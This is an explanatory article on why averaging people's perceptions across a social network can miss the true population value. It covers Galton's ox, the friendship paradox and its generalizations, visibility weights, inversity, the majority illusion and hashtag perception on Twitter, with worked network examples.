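# Why averaging opinions across a social network can miss the true population value

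## The true average, the perceived average and the network between them

People judge how common a habit, trait or opinion is partly by looking at the people they know. Groups then pool these judgments, in conversation or through a poll, and often treat the result as an accurate estimate for the population. The estimate can be wrong even when everyone reports honestly and the arithmetic is correct, because it depends on who knows whom. Network scientists, economists and psychologists have calculated how large this error should be and have looked for it in surveys, online platform data and experiments.

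The error is surprising because it seems to contradict the wisdom of the crowd, the principle that the average of many independent judgments is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual judgments.

### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) describes a contest in which visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. Some entrants were butchers and farmers, while others had little knowledge to guide them. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. The median, or middle guess, was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%. Individual guesses were generally much less accurate, and roughly half were more than 37 lb from the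 median.

Both of these published weights are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the true median was 1,208 lb and the true weight 1,197 lb. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton (1907) supplied in a follow-up letter to *Nature*, was also 1,197 lb, so the mean had no error. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) still gives the uncorrected figures of 1,207 and 1,198. Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other value as too high or too low. The mean is more useful here because the theory of averaging in networks uses means and because their errors follow a simple rule.

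A correspondent from Cornwall objected at the time that most entrants in such competitions handled cattle for a living, so the result reflected expert opinion and was no guide to the judgment of ordinary voters. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild to have come from experts, but he conceded that he had no facts to check this against. The objection has some force, because experts are less likely to share a mistaken idea of what an ox weighs, and averaging cannot correct a shared mistake.

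### What averaging removes and what it leaves

*How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* gives the example of three people whose guesses miss the truth by +12, −14 and +3. The guesses are off by almost 10 on average, but their mean is off by only a third of a unit because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel.

The general rule needs two quantities. Suppose that every guess equals the truth plus a bias b, the same for everybody, plus a random error particular to that person. Let the random errors be independent of one another, with variance σ² (the average squared size of the random part). For the mean of n guesses,

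expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

A crowd's error is its squared bias plus its variance. The variance shrinks as the crowd grows, but the bias does not depend on the crowd's size, so it is as large for a million people as for one.

Galton's figures are consistent with a bias close to zero. Wallis reports a standard deviation (σ) of about 62 lb for the single guesses. With 787 independent guesses, the random error in the mean should be about 62/√787, or 2.2 lb. Since the mean matched the exact weight, any shared bias could be a few pounds at most.

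A more recent crowd did less well than Galton's, although it was more than twenty times as large. Planet Money, an American radio programme, asked its audience online to guess the weight of a cow called Penelope. The average guess was 1,287 lb, which was 68 lb below her actual weight of 1,355 lb (WUSF, *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did*, 2015). Chance is a poor explanation, because even if single guesses had a standard deviation as large as 500 lb, the random error in the mean would be only about 4 lb. Most of the miss must therefore come from an error the guessers shared, and another 17,000 guesses from the same audience would not have helped. One possible cause is the general human tendency to underestimate large quantities, though this is conjecture in Penelope's case. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers note in *Crowd control* (2021) that showing people randomly chosen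 estimates from others does not reduce this tendency.

Averaging removes little bias when people's biases are strongly correlated, even if they aren't identical. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts the panel's random noise to 0.29 of one member's, but it reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, which leaves the panel's verdicts nearly as biased as one member's.

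*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives the usual statistical conditions for the wisdom of the crowd: individual errors must be uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and individuals must be right on average. Most discussions of how crowds go wrong focus on the first condition, because people who talk to each other stop being independent. The network error described below violates the second condition, and can do so before people talk to each other.

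### Two kinds of question

A group can estimate either the weight of an ox or the share of people who smoke by averaging its members' guesses. Unlike the ox's weight, the true share of smokers depends on what the people in the population do.

The weight of the ox didn't depend on which crowd came to Plymouth that day. Each person starts with a noisy guess about it, and formal models reflect this. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), for instance, treats every starting opinion as a random draw with a common mean and a variance that may differ from person to person. If that common mean is the true value, all the error is noise, and the network matters through how much weight it gives each person's noise relative to the others'.

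Palermo, Loreto and Cimini (2026), in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, study estimates of a trait of the population itself, using the question "What fraction of people in your country are smokers?" Each person knows whether they smoke, so there need not be any noise at the start. The true mean is the average of this attribute over all members of the population, each counted once, so a census that asked everybody about themselves would measure it exactly.

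Difficulties begin when people are asked about others instead of themselves. Hardly anyone knows the census figures, so people rely on what they see among those they know. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* that people seldom get the chance to draw a representative sample of society. If someone has ten friends, four of whom smoke, and estimates the national share of smokers at 40%, they have observed and calculated correctly, and any error comes from their friends not being representative of the country.

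Some questions mix the two kinds. An election result is a trait of the electorate, but voters who predict it also draw on polls and news, which are noisy evidence like that used to answer questions about outside facts. The distinction still matters because the same averaging procedure can be harmless for one kind of question and misleading for the other.

### Networks, contacts and perceptions

A network here is a set of people and the ties between pairs of them. The review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) begins with the simplest version, in which ties are mutual and count equally, nobody has a tie to themselves, and everyone has at least one contact. A person's degree, k, is their number of contacts. The attribute is 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for everyone else, so its average across a group is the share of that group with the trait.

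A person's local perception is the average of the attribute among their direct contacts:

local perception = (number of contacts with the trait) / k

The average local perception is the mean of all these values, with each observer counted once. A pollster would get it by asking everyone what share of their contacts smoke and averaging the answers. As Lee and Jo stress, a person's contacts are not a uniform sample of the population, so what the person sees may be skewed before they make any judgment about it.

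People also change their figures as they talk to each other. In the simplest model, DeGroot averaging, each person repeatedly replaces their own figure with an average of their contacts' figures. Under fairly mild conditions, everyone's figures converge to a single number, called the consensus value. The perception gap is either the average local perception or the consensus value, minus the true mean.

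Homophily is the tendency of ties to join people who share an attribute. Smokers, for example, tend to know other smokers. Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of homophily with a majority member in a population that is one-third minority. In a homophilic network, one of this person's six contacts belongs to the minority, so the local perception of the minority's size is 1/6, half the true share. In a network where ties mostly run between the groups, four of the six contacts belong to the minority, so the local perception is 4/6, twice the true share.

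Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, can explain why one person or group misjudges society. It does not necessarily make the average of everyone's estimates wrong, because the minority's overestimate of its own size might offset the majority's underestimate of it. The average is wrong only if these errors do not cancel, and a small example shows how this can happen.

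### A network of six people

Six people, A to F, have six ties among them: A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C and E–F. Two of them, A and E, smoke, so the true mean is 2/6, or 0.333. Each person reports the share of smokers among their contacts, not counting themselves.

| Person | Smokes | Contacts | Degree | Smokers among contacts | Local perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | B, C, D, E | 4 | E | 1/4 |
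| B | no | A, C | 2 | A | 1/2 |
| C | no | A, B | 2 | A | 1/2 |
| D | no | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| E | yes | A, F | 2 | A | 1/2 |
| F | no | E | 1 | E | 1 |

The six local perceptions add up to 3.75, so the average local perception is 0.625. The group puts smokers at nearly two thirds of the population when they are one third. Its bias, as defined above, is 0.292. A's figure is too low and the other five are too high, whereas the errors for the ox fell evenly on both sides of the true value.

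A larger population would not reduce this gap. A thousand separate copies of this network would contain 6,000 people, but the true mean would still be 0.333 and the average local perception would still be 0.625.

People may also count themselves when they think about who smokes. If each of the six includes their own case along with their contacts', the reports become 2/5 for A, 1/3 for B and C, 1/2 for D and F, and 2/3 for E. B and C now report the true average, and the average of all six reports falls to 0.456, which is considerably closer to the truth but still more than a third above it.

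Conversation does not fully correct the error. If the six keep exchanging figures, each time adopting the average of their contacts' latest ones, they will eventually agree on 0.5. This is closer to the truth than their first impressions were, but it is still wrong by half. Their agreement might even make the figure more convincing, since nobody still holds a different one that would suggest a mistake.

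The same network can also lead people to underestimate how common smoking is. If D and F smoke instead of A and E, and the ties stay the same, the true mean is still 0.333 because two of the six people smoke. But A now sees a share of 1/4, E sees 1/2 and the other four see no smokers, so the average local perception is 0.125. Repeated averaging would bring the group to 0.167.

Two of the six people smoke. In the original arrangement, the average is 0.333 when each person reports on themselves, 0.625 when each reports on their contacts, and 0.5 when they talk until they agree. These averages differ even though nobody has lied, miscounted or shown any prejudice about smokers.

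## Why people with many contacts are counted more often

In the six-person network, A causes most of the error. A smokes and has four contacts, so when everybody reports on their contacts, A is counted in four reports. D doesn't smoke and is counted only in A's report, because A is D's only contact. Yet A and D each make up one-sixth of the population.

This imbalance arises in any network where some people have more contacts than others. Sociologists first worked it out for one attribute, the number of friends a person has.

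### The friendship paradox

Scott Feld (1991), in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends than You Do*, pointed out that somebody with 40 friends appears in 40 people's circles and can make all 40 feel unpopular by comparison, while somebody with one friend can make only one person feel popular. As a result, people's friends have more friends, on average, than people do. This is the friendship paradox, a name that Lee and Jo trace to a 1999 paper by Zuckerman and Jost.

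The size of the difference follows from a short calculation. Write down every friend of every person in one long list. A person with k contacts appears on it k times, so a random entry is a given person with probability proportional to k. Picking a random tie and then one of its two ends has the same effect. The list has Σk entries, where Σ means the sum over everyone in the population. A person with k contacts adds the number k to the list's total k times, or k² altogether. The mean degree on the list is therefore

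mean degree of contacts = Σk² / Σk

Dividing the top and the bottom by the number of people gives the mean of k² over the mean of k. The mean of k² equals the variance of k plus the square of its mean, so

mean degree of contacts = mean degree + (variance of degree / mean degree)

In the six-person network, the degrees are 4, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The formula gives 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, which matches the 30/12 from the list. A variance is never negative, so contacts can't have fewer contacts on average than people do, and the two averages are equal only if everyone has the same degree.

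Feld noted the same effect in class sizes. A college with one class of 10 and one of 90 has an average class size of 50, but averaged over students, the class size is 82, because most students are in the large class.

The gap between how many friends people have and how many their friends have varies widely across networks. Feld used friendship data that James Coleman had collected in American high schools. At one school, called Marketville, girls with at least one mutual friend had 2.7 on average, and their friends had 3.4. For *The enmity paradox* (2023), Ghasemian and Christakis asked people in 176 villages in western Honduras whom they spent free time with, who their closest friend was and with whom they discussed personal matters. The 24,678 villagers had 6.89 friends on average, and these friends had 8.40. The gap was much wider on Facebook in May 2011, when users had about 190 friends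 on average and their friends had about 635, according to averages Lee and Jo cite. Feld's formula implies that the number of friends had a standard deviation of about 290, well above its mean.

These statements are about averages, so they don't guarantee that most people have fewer friends than their friends do, though most usually do. In Marketville, 80 girls had fewer friends than the average among their own friends, 41 had more and 25 had the same number. But *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman, 2020) describes a network of 1,000 people in which every pair is in contact except one. The two people in that pair have 998 contacts each and everyone else has 999. The other 998 people all have slightly more contacts than their average contact. Yet averaged over the whole network, people still have fewer contacts than their contacts do, because the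 shortfall of the two exceptions outweighs the combined surplus of everyone else. A perception gap is also an average over the group, so it can hide large differences in what individuals see.

### From friends to any attribute

Popular people are overrepresented among contacts, and so is whatever popular people tend to have. Eom and Jo (2014), in *Generalized friendship paradox in complex networks*, extended Feld's result from degree to any attribute. Call the attribute x. It can be a quantity such as income as well as a yes-or-no trait such as smoking. On the long list of contacts, a person's x appears k times, so its average there is the degree-weighted mean:

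degree-weighted mean = Σkx / Σk = mean(kx) / mean(k)

The next step uses the covariance of k and x, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive if people with many contacts tend to have high values of x, and negative if they tend to have low ones. Replacing mean(kx) by mean(k) × mean(x) + Cov(k, x) gives

degree-weighted mean = true mean + Cov(k, x) / mean degree

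If the attribute is degree itself, its covariance with degree is the variance, and the formula turns back into Feld's.

For a trait that people either have or lack, the degree-weighted mean is the true share multiplied by the ratio of the average degree of people with the trait to the average degree of everyone. In the six-person network, the two smokers, A and E, have three contacts on average, and the whole group has two. The degree-weighted mean is therefore 1.5 times the true share of 1/3, or 0.5.

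Eom and Jo tested the general result on networks of scientists who had written papers together. In one network, of 242,592 authors in the *Physical Review* journals, an author's number of coauthors had a correlation of 0.79 with number of publications but only 0.07 with citations per paper. Eom and Jo then drew authors at random and picked one random coauthor of each. The coauthors included many more prolific authors than the original draw, but hardly any more authors with highly cited papers. The formula predicts this difference, since number of publications is strongly correlated with degree and citations per paper only weakly.

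The effect can matter even when the correlation is weak. Because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, the gap can also be written as

gap = correlation of k and x × (standard deviation of k / mean of k) × standard deviation of x

If 30% of people have a trait, its standard deviation is 0.46. If the trait also has a correlation of 0.1 with degree, the degree-weighted mean would be 2.5 percentage points too high in the Honduran villages, where the standard deviation of degree was 3.79. On Facebook in 2011 it would have been 7 points too high, because numbers of friends were much more unequal there. The errors in the six-person network are so big because the correlation between smoking and degree is much higher, at 0.71.

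### When every observer counts once

The degree-weighted mean weights every entry on the list of contacts equally. A pollster would instead calculate the average local perception, which weights every observer equally. Somebody with 40 contacts supplies 40 entries to the list but only one answer to the poll.

A person's influence on the poll depends on their share of each contact's answer. D's only contact is A, so A accounts for all of D's answer. B has two contacts, so A accounts for half of B's. In general, a person accounts for 1/k of the answer of a contact who has k contacts. The sum of these fractions over all of a person's contacts is that person's visibility weight, κ (the Greek letter kappa).

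The formula for the average local perception comes from adding up the same answers in a different order. With n people, the average is

average local perception = (1/n) × Σ over observers i of [ (1/kᵢ) × the sum of x over i's contacts ]

Instead of going through the observers, go through the people they observe. Person j's attribute appears once in the answer of each of j's contacts, with a weight of one divided by that contact's degree. These weights add up to κⱼ, so

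average local perception = (1/n) × Σκⱼxⱼ = mean(κx)

The visibility weights average exactly 1. Each observer has k contacts and gives each of them a weight of 1/k, so each observer hands out a total of 1. The n observers hand out n between them, which comes to 1 per person. The mean of κx is the mean of κ times the mean of x, plus their covariance, and since the mean of κ is 1,

average local perception = true mean + Cov(κ, x)

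Cantwell and colleagues derived this result. The weights already average 1, so the result does not have to be divided by the mean degree, as the gap in the degree-weighted mean does.

For the six people, the two sets of weights are as follows.

| Person | Contacts' degrees | Visibility weight κ | Weight in the average local perception (κ/6) | Degree | Weight in the degree-weighted mean (k/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
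| A | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 | 0.417 | 4 | 0.333 |
| B | 4, 2 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.167 |
| C | 4, 2 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.167 |
| D | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.083 |
| E | 4, 1 | 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.208 | 2 | 0.167 |
| F | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |

The visibility weights add up to 6 and average 1. A's weight in the average local perception is two and a half times the 1/6 (0.167) that each person would have in a census, and ten times D's. With A and E as the smokers, the average local perception is (2.5 + 1.25)/6 = 0.625, which the group reached by reporting on contacts. The degree-weighted mean is (4 + 2)/12 = 0.5, which they reached by talking until they agreed. The average local perception is too high by exactly Cov(κ, x), or 0.292, and the degree-weighted mean is too high by exactly Cov(k, x) divided by the mean degree, or 0.333/2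 = 0.167.

The friendship paradox also holds when every observer counts once. *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes* (Evtushenko and Kleinberg, 2024) gives a short proof. A tie between two people with a and b contacts adds b/a to the average the first person observes and a/b to the average the second observes. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only if the number is 1, so each tie adds at least 2 to the sum of the observed averages. The sum of all degrees is exactly twice the number of ties. The mean of the observed averages is therefore at least the mean degree, and it is larger if any tie joins people of different degree. In the six-person network, the mean of the observed averages is 2.71, compared with 2.5 on the list of contacts and a mean degree of 2.

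The two ways of averaging can differ noticeably in real data. Feld's formula, applied to the mean and standard deviation of the Honduran villages, gives about 9.0 for the list of contacts. The lower published figure of 8.40 fits an average in which each villager counts once. In these villages, people with many friends tended to know one another, so the observers who saw popular people often had many other friends to look at, which reduced the popular people's visibility weight.

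### When the error reverses or disappears

The same formulas can also produce underestimates. If D and F smoke instead of A and E, the smokers are the two people with the fewest contacts and the lowest visibility weights. The average local perception becomes (0.25 + 0.5)/6 = 0.125 and the degree-weighted mean becomes (1 + 1)/12 = 0.167, while the true mean is still 0.333. Both covariances are now negative. Eom and Jo call this reversal the anti-GFP, where GFP stands for generalized friendship paradox. A habit that people mostly practise alone might show this reversal if those who have it also have fewer contacts.

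The overall gap vanishes in two cases. In the first, everyone has the same number of contacts, k. Each person's visibility weight is then k × 1/k = 1, so everyone counts equally and both averages are exact for any attribute.

If everyone has the same number of contacts, homophily alone leaves the group average correct, even when each person sees a very distorted picture. Suppose everyone has five contacts, a third of the population smokes, and smokers know only smokers while non-smokers know only non-smokers. Every smoker then sees a smoking rate of 100% and every non-smoker sees 0%, but the average of all the answers is exactly one third.

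The average local perception also equals the true population value if the attribute has zero covariance with the weights κ, and the degree-weighted mean does if the attribute has zero covariance with degree. An attribute can meet one condition without meeting the other.

The gap is unlikely to be exactly zero in practice, because even a randomly assigned trait will have some chance correlation with people's weights. Evtushenko and Kleinberg report that randomly assigned attributes produce a negative gap about half the time. These gaps are usually small in a large population. If the attribute values are shuffled among n people, the typical size of the gap in the average local perception is the standard deviation of κ times the standard deviation of x, divided by √(n − 1). If 30% of people have the trait and κ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical gap is about 2 percentage points in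 a village of 140 people and 0.2 points in a town of 10,000.

A large gap in a large population therefore requires a lasting connection between the trait and people's position in the network. Smoking could be connected to position if people took it up at parties, for example, or if it drove their friends away. When people guess an outside fact, such as the weight of an ox, x is the guess itself, and there is often less reason to expect popular people to guess higher or lower than others.

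### When the two gaps have opposite signs

When smokers have more contacts than other people, the average local perception of smoking is usually, but not always, too high. Cantwell and colleagues proved that the covariance between degree and κ is never negative, so they expect most attributes that correlate with one to correlate with the other.

Degree counts how many people see someone, while the visibility weight κ also depends on how many others those people see. B, C and E all have two contacts. E's weight is 1.25 because one of E's contacts, F, sees nobody else. B and C each have a weight of only 0.75, because they are seen by A, who has four contacts, and by each other, with two contacts each. If B and C are the two smokers, the degree-weighted mean is 4/12, exactly the true share, but the average local perception is 1.5/6 = 0.25, which is too low.

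A small change makes the two errors go in opposite directions. Suppose that B and C smoke ten cigarettes a day each, A smokes one, and the others none. The true mean is 3.5 a day. The degree-weighted mean is slightly too high at 44/12, or 3.67, while the average local perception is too low at 17.5/6, or 2.92. If these six people first reported what they saw and then talked until they agreed, their average estimate would rise from 2.92 to 3.67, passing the true mean.

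The correlation between smoking and degree is only 0.07 in this example, but Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2023), in *Node-based generalized friendship paradox fails*, proved that such reversals can occur even when the correlation is close to 1. They started with a small network in which the average local perception was too low, and kept adding people whose attribute equalled both their own degree and the average attribute among their contacts. These people perceive exactly their own value, so adding them doesn't change the total difference between people's perceptions and their own values. Because their attribute equals their degree, the correlation approaches 1 as more of them are added, while the gap stays negative. For any particular network, however, there is a limit below 1, and the gap cannot be negative if the correlation exceeds it.

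Evtushenko and Kleinberg also found that the correlation with degree determines the sign of both gaps, for every possible attribute, only in networks where κ is an exact straight-line function of degree. A star, in which one central person knows everyone and the others know only the centre, meets this condition. The six-person network doesn't, because B and E have the same degree but different visibility weights.

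Immune networks quickly become rare as the number of people increases. Evtushenko and Kleinberg generated random networks in which each pair of people had a 50% chance of a tie, and kept only the connected ones in which people didn't all have the same number of ties. About 65% of the four-person networks were immune, compared with 6% of the six-person networks and 2 in 100,000 of the ten-person networks.

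A reversal can be possible for some attribute without being likely for a given one. In the same random networks, the correlation between degree and κ averaged about 0.94 even where reversals were possible, so only a limited range of attributes could produce one. Evtushenko and Kleinberg looked for reversals in the Facebook friendships of 100 American colleges and universities, with about 12,800 users each on average. The attribute they used was the share of a user's friends who reported the same gender as the user, with "not reported" treated as its own category. In 9 of the 100 networks, this attribute was positively correlated with degree, yet its average among friends, with every user counted once, was lower than its average among the users themselves. The attribute is calculated from friendships, so the 9% figure may not carry over to traits like smoking. The result does show that reversals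 occur in real networks with an attribute that nobody had constructed to produce them.

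## When well-connected people are tied to poorly connected ones

The degree-weighted mean depends only on how many contacts each person has. The average local perception also depends on who those contacts are, so it can change when people switch contacts, even if everyone keeps the same number.

### Sixteen people in two networks

Suppose four people in a group of 16 smoke and have three contacts each, while the other twelve don't smoke and have one contact each. The true mean is 4/16, or 0.25. The smokers have 12 of the group's 24 contacts, counting each tie once for each person in it, so the degree-weighted mean is 0.5 regardless of who is tied to whom.

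In one possible network, each of the four smokers is the centre of a separate star, connected to three non-smokers. Each non-smoker's only contact is a smoker, so all twelve see a smoking rate of 100%, while the smokers see 0%. The average local perception is 12/16, or 0.75, three times the true share.

In another network, the four smokers all know one another and the non-smokers form six pairs. Smokers see a smoking rate of 100% among the people they know, and non-smokers see 0%. All of these estimates are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the average is 4/16, the true share.

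| | Four stars | Smokers together, others in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Degree-weighted mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Visibility weight of a smoker | 3 | 1 |
| Visibility weight of a non-smoker | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average local perception | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two networks are at opposite extremes of degree correlation, the tendency of well-connected people to have ties to other well-connected people. It is −1 in the stars, where every tie joins a person with three contacts to a person with one, and +1 in the other network, where every tie joins two people with the same number of contacts.

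### Inversity

Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2024), in *On the friendship paradox and inversity*, proposed a measure related to degree correlation that, unlike degree correlation, gives the exact gap between the two averages. Each tie is counted twice, once from each end, with one person as the observer and the other as the contact. Inversity, ρ, is the correlation across these entries between the contact's degree and one divided by the observer's degree. If it is positive, popular people tend to have contacts who have few ties.

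The formula linking the two averages takes only a few steps. When each observer counts once, the mean degree of contacts is the sum, over all entries, of the contact's degree divided by the observer's degree, and then divided by the number of people. This equals the mean degree times the average of that product over the entries. An average product is the product of the two averages plus a covariance. The average of the contacts' degrees is Feld's figure for the list of contacts, and the average of one divided by the observer's degree is 1/(mean degree). Therefore

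mean degree of contacts, observers counted once = mean degree on the list of contacts + mean degree × ρ × s(k) × s(1/k)

where s stands for a standard deviation over the entries. Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2021), in *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion*, an earlier version of the work, wrote the last term using only averages over people. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the means of k, k² and k³, and m₋₁ is the mean of 1/k, the term is

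ρ × √[ (m₁m₃ − m₂²)/m₁ × (m₋₁ − 1/m₁) ]

Rearranging the ties doesn't change the square root, which is never negative, so the sign of inversity determines which average is larger. For the 16 people, the square root is 0.5 and the mean degree on the list of contacts is 2. Inversity is +1 in the stars, which gives an average of 2.5, and −1 in the other network, which gives 1.5.

The same steps work for any attribute x if the contact's x takes the place of the contact's degree:

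average local perception = degree-weighted mean + mean degree × Cov(contact's x, 1/observer's degree)

The covariance is again calculated over the doubled list of ties. It is +1/6 in the stars and −1/6 in the other network. Multiplying by the mean degree of 1.5 gives +0.25 and −0.25, which are the differences between the two perceptions and 0.5.

Inversity alone can't predict this difference for every trait. In the earlier network of six people, inversity is positive, but when B and C are the smokers, the average local perception is below the degree-weighted mean. Both terms push the estimate up only if smokers are popular and their contacts know few other people.

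Inversity usually has the opposite sign to degree correlation, but not always, because it uses 1/k, which gives more weight to differences among people with few contacts. Going from one contact to two changes 1/k much more than going from 100 to 200 does.

The sign of inversity is hard to guess from the kind of network. Kumar and colleagues found that the average in which each observer counts once was almost twice the other average on Twitter, but about half of it on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Across 75 villages in southern India, they found that inversity was mostly negative when they treated individuals as the members of the network, and mostly positive when they merged individuals into households. Researchers could therefore find different perception gaps in the same village depending on whether they survey individuals or households.

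### The majority illusion

People may notice only whether most of their contacts smoke, not the exact share who do. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016) studied this cruder kind of perception in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, where a person sees a trait as common if more than half of their contacts have it. The majority illusion occurs when many people see a trait in most of their contacts even though it is rare in the population.

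In the four stars, 75% of people see a majority of smokers. This could change behaviour as well as beliefs. If non-smokers took up smoking whenever more than half of their contacts smoked, all twelve would start, whereas none would in the network of pairs.

To predict the size of the illusion, Lerman and colleagues first calculated aₖ, the probability that a contact of someone with k contacts has the trait:

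aₖ = Σ over k′ of P(contact has degree k′, given the observer's degree k) × P(trait, given degree k′)

A person with k contacts sees a majority if more than k/2 of them have the trait. If p(k) is the share of people with k contacts, and C(k, n) is the number of ways of choosing n people out of k, then

share who see a majority = Σₖ p(k) × Σ over n > k/2 of C(k, n) × aₖⁿ × (1 − aₖ)ᵏ⁻ⁿ

In the stars, a₁ is 1 and a₃ is 0, so the formula gives 0.75. In a large population with the same mix of degrees but random ties, aₖ would be 0.5 for everyone, and half the population would see a majority of smokers.

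The formula is a mean-field approximation, which assumes that everyone with the same degree has the same chance of encountering someone with the trait and that a person's contacts are independent draws. It therefore leaves out any tendency of smokers to know other smokers that does not come from degree. Using it also requires data on how often people of each degree are tied to people of every degree. Lerman and colleagues showed that networks with the same degrees and the same degree correlation can still differ in how strong the illusion is.

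Their best-known result comes from artificial networks of 10,000 nodes, in which the share of nodes with k contacts was roughly proportional to k^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very well-connected nodes. They gave the trait to 5% of the nodes at random, then moved it to better-connected nodes step by step. They also rewired ties to change the degree correlation. With α = 2.1, the trait could end up in a majority of the contacts of between 60% and 80% of the nodes.

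Such an extreme result requires a heavy-tailed degree distribution, a strong correlation between degree and the trait, and ties mostly between well-connected and poorly connected nodes. It also helps that a single contact can be a majority of a node's contacts. In a network with α = 2.1 and a smallest degree of 1, about 64% of nodes have only one contact, so they see a majority with the trait if that one popular contact has it. The effect was much weaker in random networks with more equal degrees.

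Lerman and colleagues then examined six real networks. Degree correlation was positive among physicists who wrote papers together (0.27), interacting human proteins (0.25) and users of the news site Digg who followed each other (0.17). It was negative in the emails of the energy company Enron (−0.11), among Twitter users (−0.14) and in links between political blogs (−0.22). In the three networks with negative correlations, as many as 60% to 70% of nodes had a majority of neighbors with a trait that only 20% of all nodes had. The effect was smaller among the physicists and the proteins.

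Lerman and colleagues used real ties but assigned the traits by the same swapping procedure as before. The percentages therefore show how large the illusion could be if a trait were concentrated among well-connected nodes, not how often real traits are concentrated that way. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) also uses a hypothetical trait in its example, which is based on the real friendships in a karate club of 34 members. If eight suitably placed members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends. That threshold is easier to meet than "more than half".

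The majority illusion can be rare for real traits. Lee and Jo describe a study by Coletto and colleagues of about 105,000 users of adult content on Tumblr, whose follower network seldom produced a majority illusion about such content. Chance alone is also unlikely to produce widespread illusions in large networks. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of random networks with randomly assigned opinions, the probability that most people see a local majority that contradicts the global one tends to zero as the network grows.

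### Networks of followers

On platforms such as Twitter (now X), a user can follow someone who doesn't follow them back, so the people a user sees can differ from the people who see that user. Each user therefore has two degrees, the number of followers and the number of accounts they follow. Both have the same mean across a closed network, because every link adds one to each total.

Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, extended the two gaps to this case. The degree-weighted mean now counts people in proportion to their followers. The average local perception still counts every observer once, and differs from the degree-weighted mean by

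mean number of accounts followed × Cov(trait of the followed account, 1/number of accounts its follower follows)

This is the earlier formula with the two roles separated. A topic looks more popular than it is when people with many followers post about it, especially if those followers follow few other accounts.

To measure the effect, Alipourfard and colleagues started with 100 Twitter users who had discussed ballot initiatives in California's 2012 election. They added the accounts these users followed, which gave 5,599 "seed" users, then added everyone the seed users followed. They gathered the posts of all these people, more than 600,000 in total, from June to November 2014. For each of the 1,153 most popular hashtags, they compared the share of people who had used it with the average share among the accounts a user followed.

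Of these hashtags, 865 (75%) looked more popular than they were. The hashtag #ferguson, about the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, had the highest perceived popularity. About 3.1% of people used it, but the average local perception was 12.1%. Hashtags about the Ice Bucket Challenge, Ebola, net neutrality and the Emmy awards also looked much more popular than they were.

Some widely used hashtags looked less popular than they were, including #oscars and several that people used to attract followers or retweets. People who posted #oscars tended to have fewer followers, and those followers tended to follow many other accounts, so both terms of the formula were negative. For several political hashtags, including #occupy and #marriageequality, the two terms had opposite signs.

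A hashtag's actual popularity poorly predicted the gap between its perceived and actual popularity. *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks* (Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the study, compares #nyc, which 2.1% of people used, with #rt, which 1.9% used. The average local perception was about 4.3% for #nyc and 0.8% for #rt.

These are real behaviours on a real network, so they are better evidence than assigned traits. But the perceptions are calculated from follow links and posts. Nobody asked the users how popular they thought a hashtag was, and they may not have read most of what the accounts they followed posted. The sample also started from a small group interested in Californian politics. Most users were included because a seed user followed them, so the "true" share describes accounts that already had an audience and may differ from the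 share among all Twitter users.

### What a shuffle removes

Studies of online platforms often report a different figure, the percentage of users who have less of something than their contacts do on average. This percentage can be very high even when there is no perception gap. Suppose ten people all know one another, and one owns ten boats while the rest own none. Nine of the ten own fewer boats than their contacts do on average. But those nine each see an average of 10/9 boats and the owner sees 0, so the average local perception is 1, the same as the true mean.

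The skewed distribution of boats alone produces the 90%. Kooti, Hodas and Lerman (2014), in *Network Weirdness*, devised a way to separate this effect from real patterns in who follows whom. They kept the links on Twitter and Digg but shuffled the values of an attribute among all the users. Shuffling preserves the attribute's distribution but removes its correlation with degree and any similarity between connected users. If most users still fall below the mean of the accounts they follow, the skewed distribution is enough to explain the result.

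After the shuffle, most users still fell below the average of the accounts they followed on most attributes, such as how much they posted. This result nearly disappeared when Kooti and colleagues used the median of the followed accounts, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Before the shuffle, most users fell below the median as well as the mean, which points to real correlations in the network.

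The share of a user's links that led to YouTube shows how misleading the mean can be. 98% of users had a lower share than the mean of the accounts they followed, even though there is little reason to expect people to follow accounts with a higher share than their own. Only 43% were below the median.

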